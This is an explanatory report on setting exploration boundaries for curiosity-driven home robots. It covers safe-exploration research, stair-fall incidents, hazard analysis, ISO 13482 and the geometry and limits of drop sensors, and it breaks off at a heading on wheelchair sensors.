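# Setting boundaries on where a learning robot may explore, so that it avoids stairs and other hazards

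## Why a robot that learns by exploring can fall down the stairs

A learning robot works out how to behave by trying actions and recording what happens. It cannot yet predict the results of some of those actions, and in a house a few of those results are serious. A wheeled robot can roll past the top step of a staircase and fall before it has any record of what a staircase is. One remedy is an exploration boundary, a limit set in advance on the places, speeds and actions the robot may try while it learns. The floor inside that limit is the permitted area. Setting such boundaries draws on robotics for sensors, maps and brakes, and on machine learning, where researchers call the underlying problem safe exploration.

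### Learning by trial

Much of the research on robots that learn this way uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the rewards its actions bring (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). The theory has four basic terms. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position, its heading and what its camera shows. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling forward 0.1 m. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action, under a rule that a designer normally writes, for example plus one for reaching the charger and minus one for bumping into a wall. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

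The robot repeatedly observes the state, acts, receives a reward, observes the new state and adjusts its policy. It tries to maximise the long-run sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In many methods, the robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the sum that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After every step, it corrects the estimate for the action it just took, using the reward it received and its estimate for the new state.

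The accuracy of these estimates depends on the robot's experience. If the robot has never turned left at the bookcase, its estimate for turning left there is still the initial value the programmer set. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would settle on the first acceptable behavior it found and might never discover a better one. It therefore needs to explore, which means taking some actions to learn what they do rather than because they already look best.

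### Random exploration and curiosity

The simplest way to explore is to act at random. Under a rule called epsilon-greedy, the robot usually takes the action it rates best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. The algorithm R-max instead uses optimism. It has the robot treat untried actions as if they were excellent, so the robot tries them and corrects its estimates from experience. Aubret and colleagues report that random exploration is effective when nearly every action brings some reward. It almost always fails when the reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, as in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross rooms and pick up objects before scoring. Household tasks also often require many correct steps before any reward.

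A common way to make a robot explore is to give it curiosity, which researchers also call intrinsic motivation. A curious robot rewards itself for novelty, surprise or growing competence, with no outside task. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) explains how the three differ. Novelty comes from comparing what the robot observes now with its memory, so a robot that has covered every corner of a bedroom earns a reward for going through a door it has never used. Surprise is the error in the robot's predictions. A robot that has only ever pushed boxes predicts that a ball will stop when the pushing stops. The ball rolls away, and the size of the error becomes the reward. Competence is improvement at reaching a goal. If a robot practising with its charger goes from docking three times in ten to six times in ten, it earns a reward for the gain, and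 the reward stops when its success rate stops rising.

None of these signals measures harm. Aubret and colleagues cite Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what they mean. A robot motivated this way scores an unfamiliar drop by the same measure as an unfamiliar rug. Baldassarre and colleagues write that such robots "get hooked" on any experience that scores as interesting, and the risks they list include entering a forbidden room and breaking fragile objects. They add that most of these robots have so far trained in simplified laboratories, which offer few things to find. A real house contains many more things to find, including some that are dangerous.

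### An example robot on an upstairs landing

A made-up example makes it possible to quantify the danger. A small wheeled home robot explores an upstairs landing, which has a staircase going down along one of its short sides and walls on the other three.

| Example robot | | Example landing | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20 kg | Floor | 4 m by 3 m |
| Radius | 0.25 m | Staircase | down, along one 3 m side |
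| Top speed | 0.5 m/s | Total drop | 2.6 m |
| Braking | 1 m/s² | Height of each step (riser) | 0.18 m |
| Delay from sensing to braking | 0.2 s | Depth of each step (tread) | 0.28 m |
| Camera | 0.5 m above the floor, at the robot's centre | | |

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the landing, 2 m from the top step, and moves 0.1 m in a random direction every second. Moves in different directions partly cancel, so after n moves of length ℓ, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is ℓ√n. After 400 moves, which take under seven minutes, this distance is 0.1 m × √400 = 2 m, the same as the distance to the top step.

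The formula assumes open floor, and the 2 m could be in any direction. On the landing, the robot's centre has about a 15% chance of crossing the top step within those 400 steps. The risk grows over a longer run because the landing is blocked on every side except the stairs. A robot that keeps wandering will eventually go over the top step, after a little under forty minutes on average.

Curiosity can shorten this a great deal. One common novelty reward is 1/√n, where n is now the number of times the robot has been at a given spot. Once the robot has covered the whole landing a hundred times, each spot on it gives a reward of 0.1, while the first spot beyond the top step gives 1. The staircase then offers the highest reward within reach, and at top speed the robot covers the 2 m in about four seconds. A reward for surprise would probably also draw the robot towards the stairs. A robot that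 has only known flat floor predicts that rolling forward will change its view slightly, but near the edge its camera begins to pick up steps that were hidden, so its predictions get worse as it approaches. A reward for competence matters less at first, though a robot that sets its own goals could well choose the hallway it can see at the bottom of the stairs.

A robot can't learn to avoid its first fall from a penalty of, say, −100 for falling, because it receives the penalty only when it falls. Until then, its estimate of the value of moving forward at the top step is the programmer's starting value, or something higher if it also receives a curiosity reward.

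A robot also learns little from one fall. Suppose a simple learner divides the floor into 0.1 m squares and keeps a separate estimate for every action in every square. The robot's centre can reach about 25 squares along the top step, and the first fall lowers the estimate for only one action in one of them. Even in that square, an epsilon-greedy robot with four actions and ε = 0.1 will still choose "forward" about once in forty visits. A neural network, which applies what it learns in one position to similar ones, would need fewer falls, but it would still need at least one unless its designers supplied the experience from another source, such as a simulator.

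A fall does little harm in a video game, because the game restarts. The example robot may be wrecked at the bottom of the stairs, and if it still runs, it can't climb back up. A 20 kg machine falling down a flight of stairs can also injure someone. The AI Incident Database's *Robot in Chinese Shopping Mall Fell off the Escalator, Knocking down Passengers* describes video of a shopping guide robot in Fuzhou that allegedly went to an escalator by itself, fell and knocked people over. Different hardware would help only in part. Tech Briefs' *Making Stair-Climbing Robots Stay Upright* mentions a multi-year field study in which even robots built for stairs failed at least 35 times more often on stairs than on level ground.

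### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known general statement of the problem. It lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

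Amodei and colleagues argue that to learn about its surroundings, every autonomous learner must sometimes take actions that do not look ideal. This exploration is dangerous because the agent does not understand the consequences of those actions well. In a toy environment the damage is limited, but in the real world a bad choice "may destroy the agent or trap it in states it can't get out of". Epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid such situations. More sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more harm than random moves, because consistently following a bad plan takes the agent further. The difference between four seconds and forty minutes on the example landing is a crude illustration of this.

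According to the paper, engineers usually hard-code a way to avoid the catastrophe. A learning helicopter, for example, might have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the machine gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. But an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in many ways, and they judge that hard-coding against every one is "unlikely to be feasible".

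A staircase is an easy case because everyone recognizes the hazard, it stays where it is, and a designer can rule it out before the robot is first switched on. The objection is stronger for the rest of the house, where someone may leave a cellar hatch open one afternoon or a loose rug may slide under the wheels beside the top step. A list of forbidden places written a month earlier would not cover either hazard.

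Of the remedies Amodei and colleagues survey, bounded exploration is the closest to an exploration boundary. If designers know that part of the state space is safe, and that the robot can recover from even the worst action there or that the action would do limited harm, they can let the robot run freely inside that area. The paper's example is a quadcopter flying far enough from the ground that a person or another control program has time to rescue it. A floor robot has a similar margin in the middle of a landing, away from the stairs. With a model of how the robot moves, designers can also check in advance whether an action would take it outside the safe area. However, a curious robot may stall at the edge of the area instead of exploring inside it.

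The alternatives all have drawbacks. Exploring in simulation removes most of the danger, but Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation. Expert demonstrations reduce how much the robot has to try for itself. The example robot could ask its owner to approve risky actions, but unless it could already tell which actions were risky, it would have to ask about every one. At one action a second, that would be 3,600 questions an hour.

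### Falls on record

Robots do fall down stairs. The two best-known cases both ended in headlines about "suicide", which say nothing useful about the cause.

The first happened in Washington, D.C. on 17 July 2017, to a K5, a 300-pound wheeled security robot from the Californian company Knightscope. According to USA Today's *Security robot drowns in a fountain* (2017), it rolled down four steps into a fountain at an office complex, days into the job and while still "learning his way around". *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017) reports that the robot was mapping the grounds, which means recording where things are. A robot can do this without ever trying an action to see what happens, so the K5 may not have been learning in the sense this section describes.

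An early report, Slate's *A Robot Security Guard Rolled Its Way Into a Fountain* (2017), supposed that the robot's vision had missed the hazard. Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) noted that the K5 was supposed to follow a prescribed route that kept it out of harm's way, and inferred that it must have decided to leave that route. Within two weeks, Knightscope gave an explanation that involved no such decision. Robitzski's *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'* quotes the company as saying that the software that detects wheel slip missed a skid on loose bricks, which made the "cliff identification system not suitable for that instance". The statement does not explain how a missed skid defeated the cliff detector, and it is the manufacturer's account of its own product, though Keating adds that it rests on data from the robot's black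 box. If this account is right, a patch of bad paving was enough to make the K5 fall despite its safe route and drop detector.

Less is known about the second case. The city of Gumi in South Korea had used a robot to carry documents since August 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs* reports that it fell at around 4 p.m. on 20 June 2024, on the stairs between the second and first floors of the city council building. The robot dropped about 2 m and stopped working. Witnesses had seen it spinning in place just before the fall. Its job did not involve stairs, since The Star's *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024) notes that it could call an elevator and change floors on its own. The company that supplied the robot took it away for analysis, but no findings seem to be public. The spinning is consistent with a fault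 in the steering or in the robot's estimate of its own position, but that is a guess.

Neither robot is known to have been exploring in order to learn. The two falls are evidence about stairs and how ordinary safeguards fail, but the case that curiosity adds to the danger rests on the reasoning above. News reports and incident records from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to include a stair fall by an exploring robot either. The closest recent cases are collisions involving delivery robots in Chicago. After video showed a Coco robot beside a pile of shattered glass, the company confirmed that it had crashed into a bus shelter, according to Government Technology. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove into the glass wall of a different bus shelter. Serve said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall (AI Incident Database, 2026).

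## Deciding which hazards to exclude and which to leave for learning

A boundary can keep a robot away only from hazards that someone has thought of. Safety engineers call the work of finding them hazard analysis. For an exploring robot, this means listing everything the robot can reach, imagining the worst thing it could do with each item and rating the result. The designers then decide whether to exclude each hazard, limit the robot's contact with it or leave it for the robot to learn about.

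### Listing what the robot can reach

Engineers usually identify hazards by working out how each of a machine's tasks could go wrong. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, argue that this misses "non-mission interactions", the encounters a robot has only because it shares a space with other things. In their example of a robot waiter in a café, the designers will plan for customers, tables and drinks, but may overlook a hole in the floor, a child who isn't ordering anything or a guide dog. A robot that explores out of curiosity has no such tasks, so nearly everything it meets is a non-mission interaction, and a hazard list based on its tasks would be almost empty.

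Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis starts from the robot's surroundings. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) developed the method in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* and applied it in several small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Analysts work through a set of guide-words, each naming a kind of thing the robot might encounter, and record in a table what harm the encounter could do. The aim is to consider every category, since nobody can list every instance. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that they have no proof that the guide-words cover everything, and that the number of combinations may make the method impractical. Most workshop participants who tried it were robotics researchers and students, and few were safety engineers.

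A simple way to list the hazards in a house is to go round it at the robot's height with every inside door open, because a closed door may be opened later. The list should include anything the robot can touch, push, pull or knock over, including things that are there only some of the time, such as a mop bucket or an open cellar hatch.

### Rating the worst action

The analyst then imagines the worst exploratory action for each item. It is safer to assume that a robot that seeks out novelty will eventually try every action open to it. Conventional risk estimation suits such a robot poorly because it combines an event's severity with its likelihood, so a serious but rare event can score low.

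Exploration also involves many actions, so even rare errors add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Suppose the example robot's drop sensor misses the top step once in 1,000 approaches on average. If the robot approaches the stairs 1,000 times while it learns, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

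The worst action gets four ratings. Severity is the amount of damage it would do. Reversibility is whether the robot or its owner could undo its effects, including whether the robot could return to where it started. Danger to people and animals is rated separately so that a low repair bill can't offset an injury. The last rating is how reliably the robot can sense the hazard in time to act.

A decision rule follows from the ratings:

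1. Exclude the hazard if the worst action is irreversible or could injure a person or an animal.
2. Limit the robot's contact with it if the damage would be costly but recoverable. The robot may go there, but only slowly, gently or with someone watching.
3. Leave everything else for learning.

The rule has to be stricter when sensing is poor. If the robot can't see a cable, a speed limit that applies only when it sees one gives no protection. The designers then have to exclude the cable by some other means, such as a mark on the map or a closed door, or apply the speed limit everywhere. When a rating is uncertain, they should use the worse value.

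Taken literally, the first step would exclude almost everything, because it is possible to imagine almost any object injuring someone. One way to avoid this is to rate each hazard twice, first with the robot unrestricted and then under the strictest limit the designers can enforce. If nobody could be hurt under that limit, and any damage would be recoverable, the hazard belongs in the group left for learning.

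### Comparing a fall with a bump

A limit is enough for a wall but not for a staircase because falling down the stairs releases about 200 times as much energy as hitting the wall. If the example robot falls the full height of the stairs, it releases 20 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 2.6 m, or about 510 J. If it hits a wall at its top speed, the collision involves ½ × 20 kg × (0.5 m/s)² = 2.5 J. That is the energy of a 1.3 cm drop, whereas a fall of just one 0.18 m step releases 35 J.

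Halving the robot's speed cuts the energy of the bump to a quarter, about 0.6 J. It also gives the robot a better chance of stopping before the edge, but it barely reduces the energy of the fall, because nearly all of that energy comes from the height.

Energy is useful only for comparing impacts. A robot could start a house fire by nudging a portable heater against a curtain, which may take less than 1 J.

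### The rule applied to a house

The table below applies the rule to the example robot, which has no arm. The ratings are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Hazard | Worst exploratory action | Reversible? | Could it injure? | Sensing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Rolls over the top step | No | Yes, anyone below | Fair at close range | Exclude |
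| Balcony | Pushes a plant pot off the edge, or falls | No | Yes, anyone below | Poor if the railing is glass | Exclude |
| Water | Tips over a bucket and soaks its battery | No | Yes, by slips or shocks | Poor | Exclude |
| Heat | Pushes a heater against a curtain | No | Yes, by fire | Poor with an ordinary camera | Exclude |
| Cables | Winds one round a wheel and keeps pulling | Usually | Depends on what is attached | Poor, because they are thin | Exclude if anything hot, heavy or breakable is attached; otherwise limit the pulling force |
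| Glass | Breaks a vase or a pane | No | Yes, by cuts | Poor, because it is transparent | Exclude |
| Pets | Runs over a paw | Not always | Yes | Fair, but they move fast | Exclude contact |
| Small children | Knocks a toddler over | Not always | Yes | Fair, but they move fast | Exclude; no exploring with a child in the room |
| Doors | Pinches fingers, or shuts itself in | Usually | Yes, if someone is near | Good | Limit to inside doors, slowly, with nobody near |
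| Private rooms | Records someone undressing | No, once the recording has spread | Not physically | None | Exclude |
| Soft furniture | Drives into the sofa | Yes | No | Good | Leave for learning |

A fixed zone on the map can keep the robot away from a staircase, but the zone around a child or pet has to move with them. Someone has to tell the robot which rooms are private, because no sensor can detect that.

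Most rows in the table are marked for exclusion because the table is a list of hazards. Chairs, rugs, cardboard boxes, balls and most of the floor can be left for the robot to explore, like the sofa, and a curious robot can learn a good deal from them.

### How the robot's body changes the list

These ratings apply only to the example robot's body. A 4 kg robot vacuum falling down the same stairs would release about 100 J, which is less likely to injure someone but could still break the vacuum. A small drone could fly over the top step safely, but a ceiling fan would endanger it. If the example robot had an arm, the analyst would also have to rate the stove, the drawers and everything on the tables.

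Stairs are a hazard even for robots built to climb them. *A stair-climbing robot that catches itself when it falls* (Asia Research News, 2026), the Singapore University of Technology and Design's account of its own work, describes a system that braces a robot mid-fall. The university developed it because robots often fail on stairs, including those designed for climbing. Project leader Mohan Rajesh Elara told Tech Briefs that the causes include control errors, uncertain sensor readings, slipping wheels, unfamiliar step shapes and people. Planning can reduce some of these risks, but it can't stop someone from walking into the robot from above.

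The SUTD team identified five ways of falling on stairs: straight backwards, two kinds of pivoting fall and two sideways falls. They calculated that an arm mounted at the back of the robot needs at least three joints to brace against all five, and designed such an arm for a commercial tracked robot. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller to move the arm's joints. In each trial, a force knocked the robot backwards or sideways. The controller earned rewards if the robot finished upright and stable, and penalties if it flipped over, fell off the stairs or moved the arm unnecessarily.

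Asia Research News reports that five trained controllers stopped the fall and steadied the robot in an average of 69.4% of trials. Hand-written rules succeeded in 38.6% and often made things worse by flailing the arm. Successful catches took an average of 4.25 seconds, within the team's target of 10 seconds. The team also tested the controllers, without retraining, on robots 10% larger or smaller and on steps of different dimensions. The best controller had an 87% success rate on the larger robot but did worse on the smaller one, which was less stable.

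These results all come from simulation, and the team has not yet tested the arm on a physical robot. Even if a physical robot matched the simulated rate, about three falls in ten would continue. The researchers acknowledge that this does not meet safety standards for a protective function working alone, and they plan to combine it with brakes and fall prevention. Under the decision rule, stairs therefore remain excluded for a climbing robot that learns by trial, because its worst action there could still injure someone. Such a robot could learn about stairs in simulation, as the bracing controller did.

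Studies of infants raise the related question of whether a learner that has come to avoid drops will still avoid them after its way of moving changes. Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph of New York University tested about 50 children at the edge of a real drop. SRCD's *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), a press release from the publisher of the study's journal, describes an adjustable drop of up to 90 cm with no safety glass. Caregivers encouraged the infants to come down, and an experimenter caught any who began to fall.

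The experienced 12-month-old crawlers went down drops they could manage and refused the ones they couldn't. New walkers of the same age tried to walk over impossibly large drops, including the full 90 cm. Experienced 18-month-old walkers got down risky drops by other means, such as backing or scooting, instead of trying to walk. Kretch and Adolph concluded that infants learn the limits of one way of moving rather than a general fear of heights. The review article *Fear of Heights in Infants?* also explains avoidance by how an infant's body and skills relate to the surface ahead.

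Burnay's later study, *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, complicates this result. It tested 25 infants after about three months of crawling, then again after about three weeks and five months of walking. Infants who had learned to avoid drops while crawling still avoided them when walking. Unlike Kretch and Adolph, who compared different children at each stage, Burnay tested the same infants each time, so the earlier sessions may have taught them something. It is therefore unsettled whether avoidance learned while crawling carries over to walking.

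Infants differ from robots, but the disagreement is still a reason for caution. If the owner fits the example robot with new wheels, a heavier battery or a tray, the designers should repeat the hazard analysis rather than rely on any avoidance the robot learned before. A robot exploring an empty landing also has nobody standing by to catch it, as the infants in these experiments did.

### Limiting contact instead of forbidding it

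For the middle group of hazards, which are harmful but recoverable, the robot needs a limit that still lets it learn. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) tested one way of doing this with a robot hand, first in simulation and then on a real one. The task was to press a block with more than 5 N of force, roughly the weight of half a kilogram.

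They measured impact as the rise in force from one moment to the next, so a steady push cost nothing and a sudden knock cost a lot. The penalty for an impact of m newtons at a fingertip was m × (1 − a), where a, the acceptability of the impact, was

a = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

This formula gives a penalty of about 0.12 for an impact of 1 N, 1 for 2 N, and almost 5 for 5 N.

When the simulated hand received only the task reward and this penalty, it learned to touch nothing, because it was penalized before it had ever completed the task and avoiding all contact was the easiest way to stop the penalties. When it received a curiosity reward for surprising movements and no penalty, it explored roughly, with peak impacts of 5 to 15 N. With both the curiosity reward and the penalty, peak impacts fell to between 0 and 5 N, but the hand mostly explored unusual finger positions and seldom touched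 the block.

In the version that worked, a separate set of neural networks predicted how large the penalty for each action would be, and the hand earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. Huang and colleagues reduced this reward for heavy impacts, because otherwise the hand would have earned a large reward for a violent blow whenever the networks predicted its penalty badly. The hand then explored by touching the block lightly, and it learned the pressing task as fast as a hand with no penalty.

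A second task used a fragile block that counted as broken if an impact exceeded 3 N. A hand trained only on the task reward broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid it, while a hand trained with curiosity about the penalty learned to press it. In tests on a real hand with a foam block, the method that used curiosity about the penalty was also the most consistent at the fragile task, though each method had only three training runs.

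These results show that a penalty alone can stop a robot from learning about something it could safely have touched, and that choosing what the robot is curious about can prevent this. The tasks were simple, with one block and no camera. More importantly, the robot learns from bumps it has already had. That is acceptable for a sofa or a cardboard box, where the first bump does little harm, but not for a staircase.

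### What the international standard requires

Manufacturers of home robots already have a standard for hazard analysis, the International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually called ISO 13482. It covers robots that work close to people, such as mobile servants. It mainly addresses harm to people but, where appropriate, also covers harm to pets and property.

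The standard divides risk assessment into identifying the hazards and estimating the risk from each. An annex lists significant hazards to start from, and separate clauses cover incorrect autonomous decisions, navigation errors and limits on the space in which a robot operates. ISO notes that the sources of hazards are often unique to a particular robot system, and that not every hazard on the list applies to every robot. When the standard came out, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury. So although a 2.5 J bump involves far less energy than a fall, that figure doesn't prove the bump is harmless to a toddler.

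ISO is revising the 2014 edition under the new title *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The revision was last known to be a final draft awaiting formal approval, a stage that began in July 2025 according to ISO. ISO does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so the 2014 edition remains in force. In a draft that ISO circulated in 2024, the scope is mainly human safety and no longer mentions pets and property. The draft also excludes robot toys and refers readers to other standards for cleaning robots.

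The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticised the revision in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The article's introduction overstates the gaps in the update, describing it as covering hazard identification and risk assessment without setting limits, proposing test methods or providing for enforcement. The 2024 draft has sections on verification for most hazards, binding performance requirements for safety functions and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The British standards body BSI also sells a companion report on the existing standard, with test methods that include the reliability of autonomous decisions, though these are only guidelines.

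Lee's own claim is narrower and more convincing: the standard has no binding criteria or tests for hazards that arise because a person and a robot keep changing each other's behavior. For example, a toddler who chases the robot changes where it goes, and its new path changes what the toddler does next. The 2024 draft also has no heading about robots that learn by trial and error, so a manufacturer that wanted an exploration boundary would have to derive it from the general clauses on autonomous decisions and operating space.

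Lee also objects to fixing a narrow operating range for home robots, since a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults is of little use in a home. This objection applies less to an exploration boundary, which need not restrict what the robot does after it has finished learning.

### What a list of objects misses

Even a complete list of objects can miss a hazard created by how two of them are connected. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot recognizes both objects and keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table.

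A table like the one above would list the pitcher under glass and the cord under cables, and the robot could follow both rules without touching the pitcher. The example robot has no arm, but it could do the same damage by catching the cord in a wheel. Listing every relationship in advance isn't practical, because a room with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs and the connections change whenever someone moves a lamp.

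There is some evidence that misreading a scene is a bigger weakness than failing to obey a rule. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images and enforces them on a four-legged robot. The robot kept to the boundary when it was correct, and the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary.

Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot should treat an unresolved fact as unknown instead of safe. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask someone, and leave the lamp alone until it knows. The example robot could apply this by stopping whenever something it is pulling resists and it can't see the other end. Analysts can help by asking, for each item on the list, what it is attached to, what it rests on and what it holds up.

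The robot's load can also create a hazard that a list of household objects would miss. In one test that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If the example robot were carrying a cup of hot tea, braking hard at the top step could prevent a fall but scald someone standing next to it. A gentler stop would avoid both accidents, but the robot would have to start braking further from the edge.

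## Detecting stairs and other drops in time to stop

Excluding the stairs is only useful if the robot can tell where they are. Someone can mark them on a map before learning starts, but the map won't show a newly opened hatch, and the robot may be wrong about its own position. The robot also needs sensors that detect a drop while it still has room to stop.

### Why a drop is harder to see than a wall

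A drop, which robotics papers call a negative obstacle, is harder to detect from a distance than a wall because the floor in front of it hides it. A wall rises into the robot's view, so a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can detect it from across the room.

The robot's camera is 0.5 m above the floor. From the middle of the example landing, 2 m from the stairs, its line of sight over the top step falls 0.25 m per metre, so it would not reach the floor below until 10.4 m beyond the top step. In most houses it would hit a wall first. The whole staircase is hidden below that line, so the image shows the landing, an edge and then something far away.

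Distance makes drops even harder to detect. Goodin, Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar*, cite an earlier result that the angle an upright obstacle fills in the sensor's view shrinks in proportion to 1/R, where R is its distance, while the angle a drop fills shrinks in proportion to 1/R². A box of height H fills roughly H/R. A hole of width w fills roughly hw/R², where h is the height of the sensor, because a hole, like a strip of floor, looks flatter the further away it is. From the example robot's camera, a box 0.3 m tall fills about 8° at 2 m and about 4° at 4 m. An open hatch 0.6 m across fills about 3° at 2 m and less than 1° at 4 m.

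Goodin and colleagues also simulated an off-road vehicle with a lidar 2 m above the ground, driving towards a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep. They ran 25 approaches at each of seven speeds, and the lidar never detected the hole. Their formulas had predicted that the lidar would detect it at close range, but too few laser points landed inside the hole to measure its shape. Lidars on a drone flying at 40 m could detect the hole from 60 to 110 m away, because they scanned it from above.

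### When the first step comes into view

The height of the sensor also decides when a robot on the landing can first see a step. The first tread is 0.18 m below the landing and extends 0.28 m from it. A line of sight that just clears the top step falls by h/D for every metre, where D is the camera's distance from the edge. It lands on the tread only if it falls 0.18 m before it has travelled 0.28 m, so the camera sees nothing of the tread until

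h/D > 0.18/0.28, or D < 1.56h.

The lower treads don't appear any earlier, because the edges of the steps all lie on one line with the same slope. Goodin and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a rectangular hole of depth d, whose bottom comes into view only within a distance hw/d.

The camera then has to see the tread early enough. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the example robot rolls 0.1 m during its 0.2 s delay and another 0.125 m while braking, a total of 0.225 m. Its front is 0.25 m ahead of the camera, so the camera must detect the stairs from at least 0.475 m. (The full margin formula, in the next section, adds allowances for error.)

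| Camera height | First tread visible from | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.16 m | none: 0.32 m too late |
| 0.3 m | 0.47 m | none: about 1 cm too late |
| 0.5 m | 0.78 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 m | 1.56 m | 1.08 m |

With its camera 0.5 m above the floor, the example robot has 0.30 m to spare, which it covers in 0.6 s. If the camera were only 0.3 m high, the robot could no longer stop in time by looking for steps. Even at a height of 0.5 m, the camera sees only the outer 6 cm of the tread from 0.6 m away.

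The camera also has to point far enough down, because the line of sight to the first tread slopes at least 33° below horizontal. *Quadruped Obstacle Avoidance and Footstep Planning with Distributed Low-cost Time-of-Flight Sensors* (Caroleo, Mahamoodally and colleagues, 2026) lists a field of view of 87° by 58° for its robot's depth cameras. If such a camera faced straight ahead, it would see only 29° below horizontal, so it could not see a tread from the landing however close the robot came.

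### Infrared cliff sensors

The simplest drop detector avoids this geometry by looking at the floor directly underneath the robot. Google Patents' *Robot obstacle detection system*, an expired patent for a cleaning robot, explains how one works:

1. An infrared lamp under the robot shines a narrow beam at the floor at an angle.
2. A light detector next to the lamp points at the same small patch from the opposite angle. The beam and the detector's view overlap fully only at the height where the floor should be.
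3. If the floor is there, it reflects the beam into the detector.
4. If the floor is lower, the overlap shrinks and the detector receives less light.
5. When the signal falls below a fixed threshold, the robot turns away.

The lamp flickers several thousand times a second, and the detector responds only to light that flickers at the same rate. This is meant to filter out light from the sun, fluorescent lamps and remote controls. The cleaning robot also had to cross extension cords and door thresholds, so the designers designed it not to react to height differences of less than ⅝ inch (1.6 cm).

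Because the circuit treats a missing reflection as a drop, a lamp that burns out will also stop the robot, which is the safer way to fail. The same logic causes the sensor's best-known false alarm, in which black carpet can look like a drop because it absorbs infrared light. According to the patent, designers should set the threshold so that the sensor still detects the darkest flooring available, but an owner may buy a darker rug than any they tested. The robot then won't cross the rug, which is harmless unless the owner tapes over the sensors to make it move. The tape reflects the beam even at the top of the stairs, so the robot can no longer detect the drop.

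The sensor can also make the opposite error and miss a drop, for several reasons. Dirt on its window can scatter the lamp's light back into the detector, which then receives the signal it would get from a floor. Strong sunlight can overwhelm the detector. The patent presents the flickering beam as a solution but reports no tests. *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair* (Favey, Farcy and colleagues, 2021) describes a common series of infrared distance sensors as unusable in direct sunlight, even indoors near a window. A sensor may also miss a shallow step, particularly if its designers lowered the threshold to cope with dark carpet and the lower floor is pale or shiny. The 0.18 m risers of the example staircase are much too deep to be missed this way, but a single step of 2 or 3 cm might be, and it could still trap a small robot.

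Cliff sensors also impose a speed limit, because they detect a drop only when they are already over it. Suppose the sensor sits 5 cm ahead of the wheels and the robot starts braking 0.02 s after the signal disappears. It must then stop within 5 cm:

0.02v + v²/(2 × 1 m/s²) ≤ 0.05 m.

The highest speed v that satisfies this is about 0.3 m/s, below the example robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s. With the robot's ordinary delay of 0.2 s, the limit falls to 0.17 m/s. Even with the faster reaction, the sensor would have to sit 13.5 cm ahead of the wheels to protect the robot at top speed. A robot that can reverse needs the same protection at the back.

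The reaction time in this calculation has to be measured on the complete robot, with all its software running. *Stop to Decide* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that climbed steps to a platform 50 cm high and shorter in length than its body. The robot detected the top from the change in its tilt. When the program that controlled the climb shared a computer with the vision software, the control program ran only about 15 times a second and detected the top too late, so the robot could walk off the far side. The fault did not appear when the same robot ran a stripped-down program.

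### Drop sensors for wheelchairs

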